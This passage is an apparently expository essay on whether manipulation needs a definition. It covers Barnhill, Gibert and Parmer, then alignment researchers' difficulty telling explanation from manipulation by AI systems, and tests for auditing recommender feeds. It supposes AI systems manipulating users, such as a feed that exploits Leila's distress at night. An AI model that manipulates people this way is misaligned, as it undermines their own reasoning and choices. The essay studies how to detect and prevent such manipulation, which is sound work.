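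Barnhill doubts that philosophers will ever agree on a definition, and thinks a neat one could do harm. If a regulator defined manipulation as hidden influence, it would exclude from its inquiry a political advertisement that openly stirred up racial fear, because a journalist had used the wrong word for it. She calls this "a kind of practical ethics malpractice". She also warns against assuming that calling an influence manipulative settles how to judge it or respond to it, since a manipulative influence can be permissible, or wrong but not something anyone should forbid.

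In Ben's case, applying her method would mean setting aside whether autoplay is manipulation. The troubling feature is that the service relies on his being too tired to stop it. We could then ask the easier questions of whether a company may do that to a paying customer and what would be lost by leaving autoplay off until someone turns it on.

Barnhill also wants to look beyond individuals, because people complain about the manipulation of elections and public opinion as well as of voters. Fake accounts can make a candidate look popular, and the appearance of support may win real supporters. This interferes with the way opinion normally changes, even if the effect on each voter is tiny. If a party noticed that the chronological feed favours frequent posters and set up hundreds of accounts to post every few minutes, it would be manipulating the feed, and through it the public, though the site's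 own software would still not be manipulating anyone.

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) gives a more theoretical reason to do without a definition. She holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of the target against interference. If she is correct, we can work out which rights people have without knowing exactly what manipulation is. In one of her examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe so that he will take bad risks. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong, so making people reason worse can't be what makes manipulation wrong.

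In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to Gibert, Parmer (2024) doubts that the examples show this. Basketball players may have accepted a convention that allows taunting, in which case manipulation could still be wrong by default, with basketball an exception. He also doesn't see why debating rights would be easier than debating definitions, particularly since one of those rights might be a right not to be manipulated. In one of Gibert's cases, Molly wants to date Tom, who is short. She tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert assumes this right without a theory to explain why people have it but have no right against manipulation.

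The same difficulty arises with Leila. On Gibert's view, we have to name the right that the feed infringes. It might be a right not to have a company use her distress to keep her awake. That sounds plausible, but also very like a right against one kind of manipulation. Parmer adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and that if Gibert is right, they have all misdescribed what is wrong. Barnhill's advice avoids this objection because she treats the complaint as a reason to investigate, without claiming that it is mistaken.

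### Explaining and manipulating

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, want an exact definition of manipulation because they would like to train systems not to manipulate anyone. Some have come to doubt that anyone can write one without building in human values.

Their argument starts from the fact that an AI system explaining a difficult subject has to simplify, leave things out, and stress whatever will help the listener. A clever manipulator does the same, and can do it without saying anything false. The difference seems to be whether the listener understands the subject better afterwards. But rewarding a system for producing understanding means rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which was the original worry. A maths tutor, for example, is harmless because we approve of the state of mind it aims to produce.

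Better understanding doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Suppose a gambler believes that machine A pays $1 a go on average and machine B pays $2. In fact A pays $0.50 and B pays $0.67. She overestimates both but plays B, the better machine. Someone who wants her to switch shows her hundreds of genuine results from B. She learns that B pays about $0.67, still believes that A pays $1, and switches to A. Everything she learned was true and her beliefs are more accurate than before, yet it is natural to say that she was manipulated.

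Another problem is that people don't have a complete set of goals for a system to respect. They work out what they want partly by talking to others, and they tend to call an influence advice if they welcome it and manipulation if they don't. Intuitively, advice leaves the choice to the person's own free will, while manipulation makes them carry out the manipulator's will. This distinction is hard to apply because every choice has earlier causes, and it gets harder the better a system can predict how each remark will change someone's mind.

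One proposed remedy is to build a system that informs people without regard to what they end up believing. Such a system would be a bad teacher, because a good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and keeps trying new explanations until the pupil understands.

Other researchers reply that a better definition may exist even if some simple ones fail, and that teachers measure understanding reasonably well every day. Teachers can do this for fractions because parents, teachers and pupils agree about what there is to understand. It is harder in religion or politics, where some families see indoctrination in what others consider education. The argument they are answering does seem to show that no definition of manipulation can be neutral about values, but that is no reason to give up on defining it. Toxicologists can work with a definition of poison that depends on what is bad for the creature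 that swallows it, although people agree more readily that death is bad than they agree about politics.

### A test for a particular job

An engineer who has to approve a ranking by a deadline can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition, and she can't use a cluster with no boundary to decide. Like Sunstein's legislators, she needs only a test that works well enough for that decision.

The right test depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A prosecutor seeking a large fine should use a narrow test, such as deception, because a wrong verdict would do serious harm and a false label is relatively easy to prove. An engineer looking for problems can use a broad one, since a false alarm would waste only an afternoon. She might begin with rewarded influence, which would flag Leila's feed, the maths tutor and Omar's app. She could then tell users how each system works and ask whether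 they accept what it does to them. Omar and the tutor's pupils would accept it, but Leila would not. The engineer could then stop the feed from using the time of night or signs of distress, and check whether Leila still saw as many upsetting posts.

That procedure would miss the shopping shelf and autoplay, because neither depends on a trained system. The company would need a separate check that its labels are true, and another for features that people keep trying to switch off. None of these checks requires a theory of manipulation, but someone has to decide which to run, and the ideas for them come from the definitions.

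Doing without a shared definition still causes problems. If one auditor tested the six cases for deception and another tested them for indifference, the first would report manipulation in one case and the second in four, though both reported honestly. A newspaper that compared their figures might conclude that one company was four times as manipulative as another. A list of troubling features also gives little guidance about a new technique, whereas even a rough definition can apply to it as soon as it appears.

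Companies would benefit most from the confusion, since each could choose a definition that clears it. The video service would say manipulation has to be hidden, and Leila's platform would say it has to be intentional. The makers of the shopping app might point out that their customers are happy with the kettles they bought. Auditors could prevent some of this by announcing which test they will use before they look at the results, and by reporting the results of the other tests as well.
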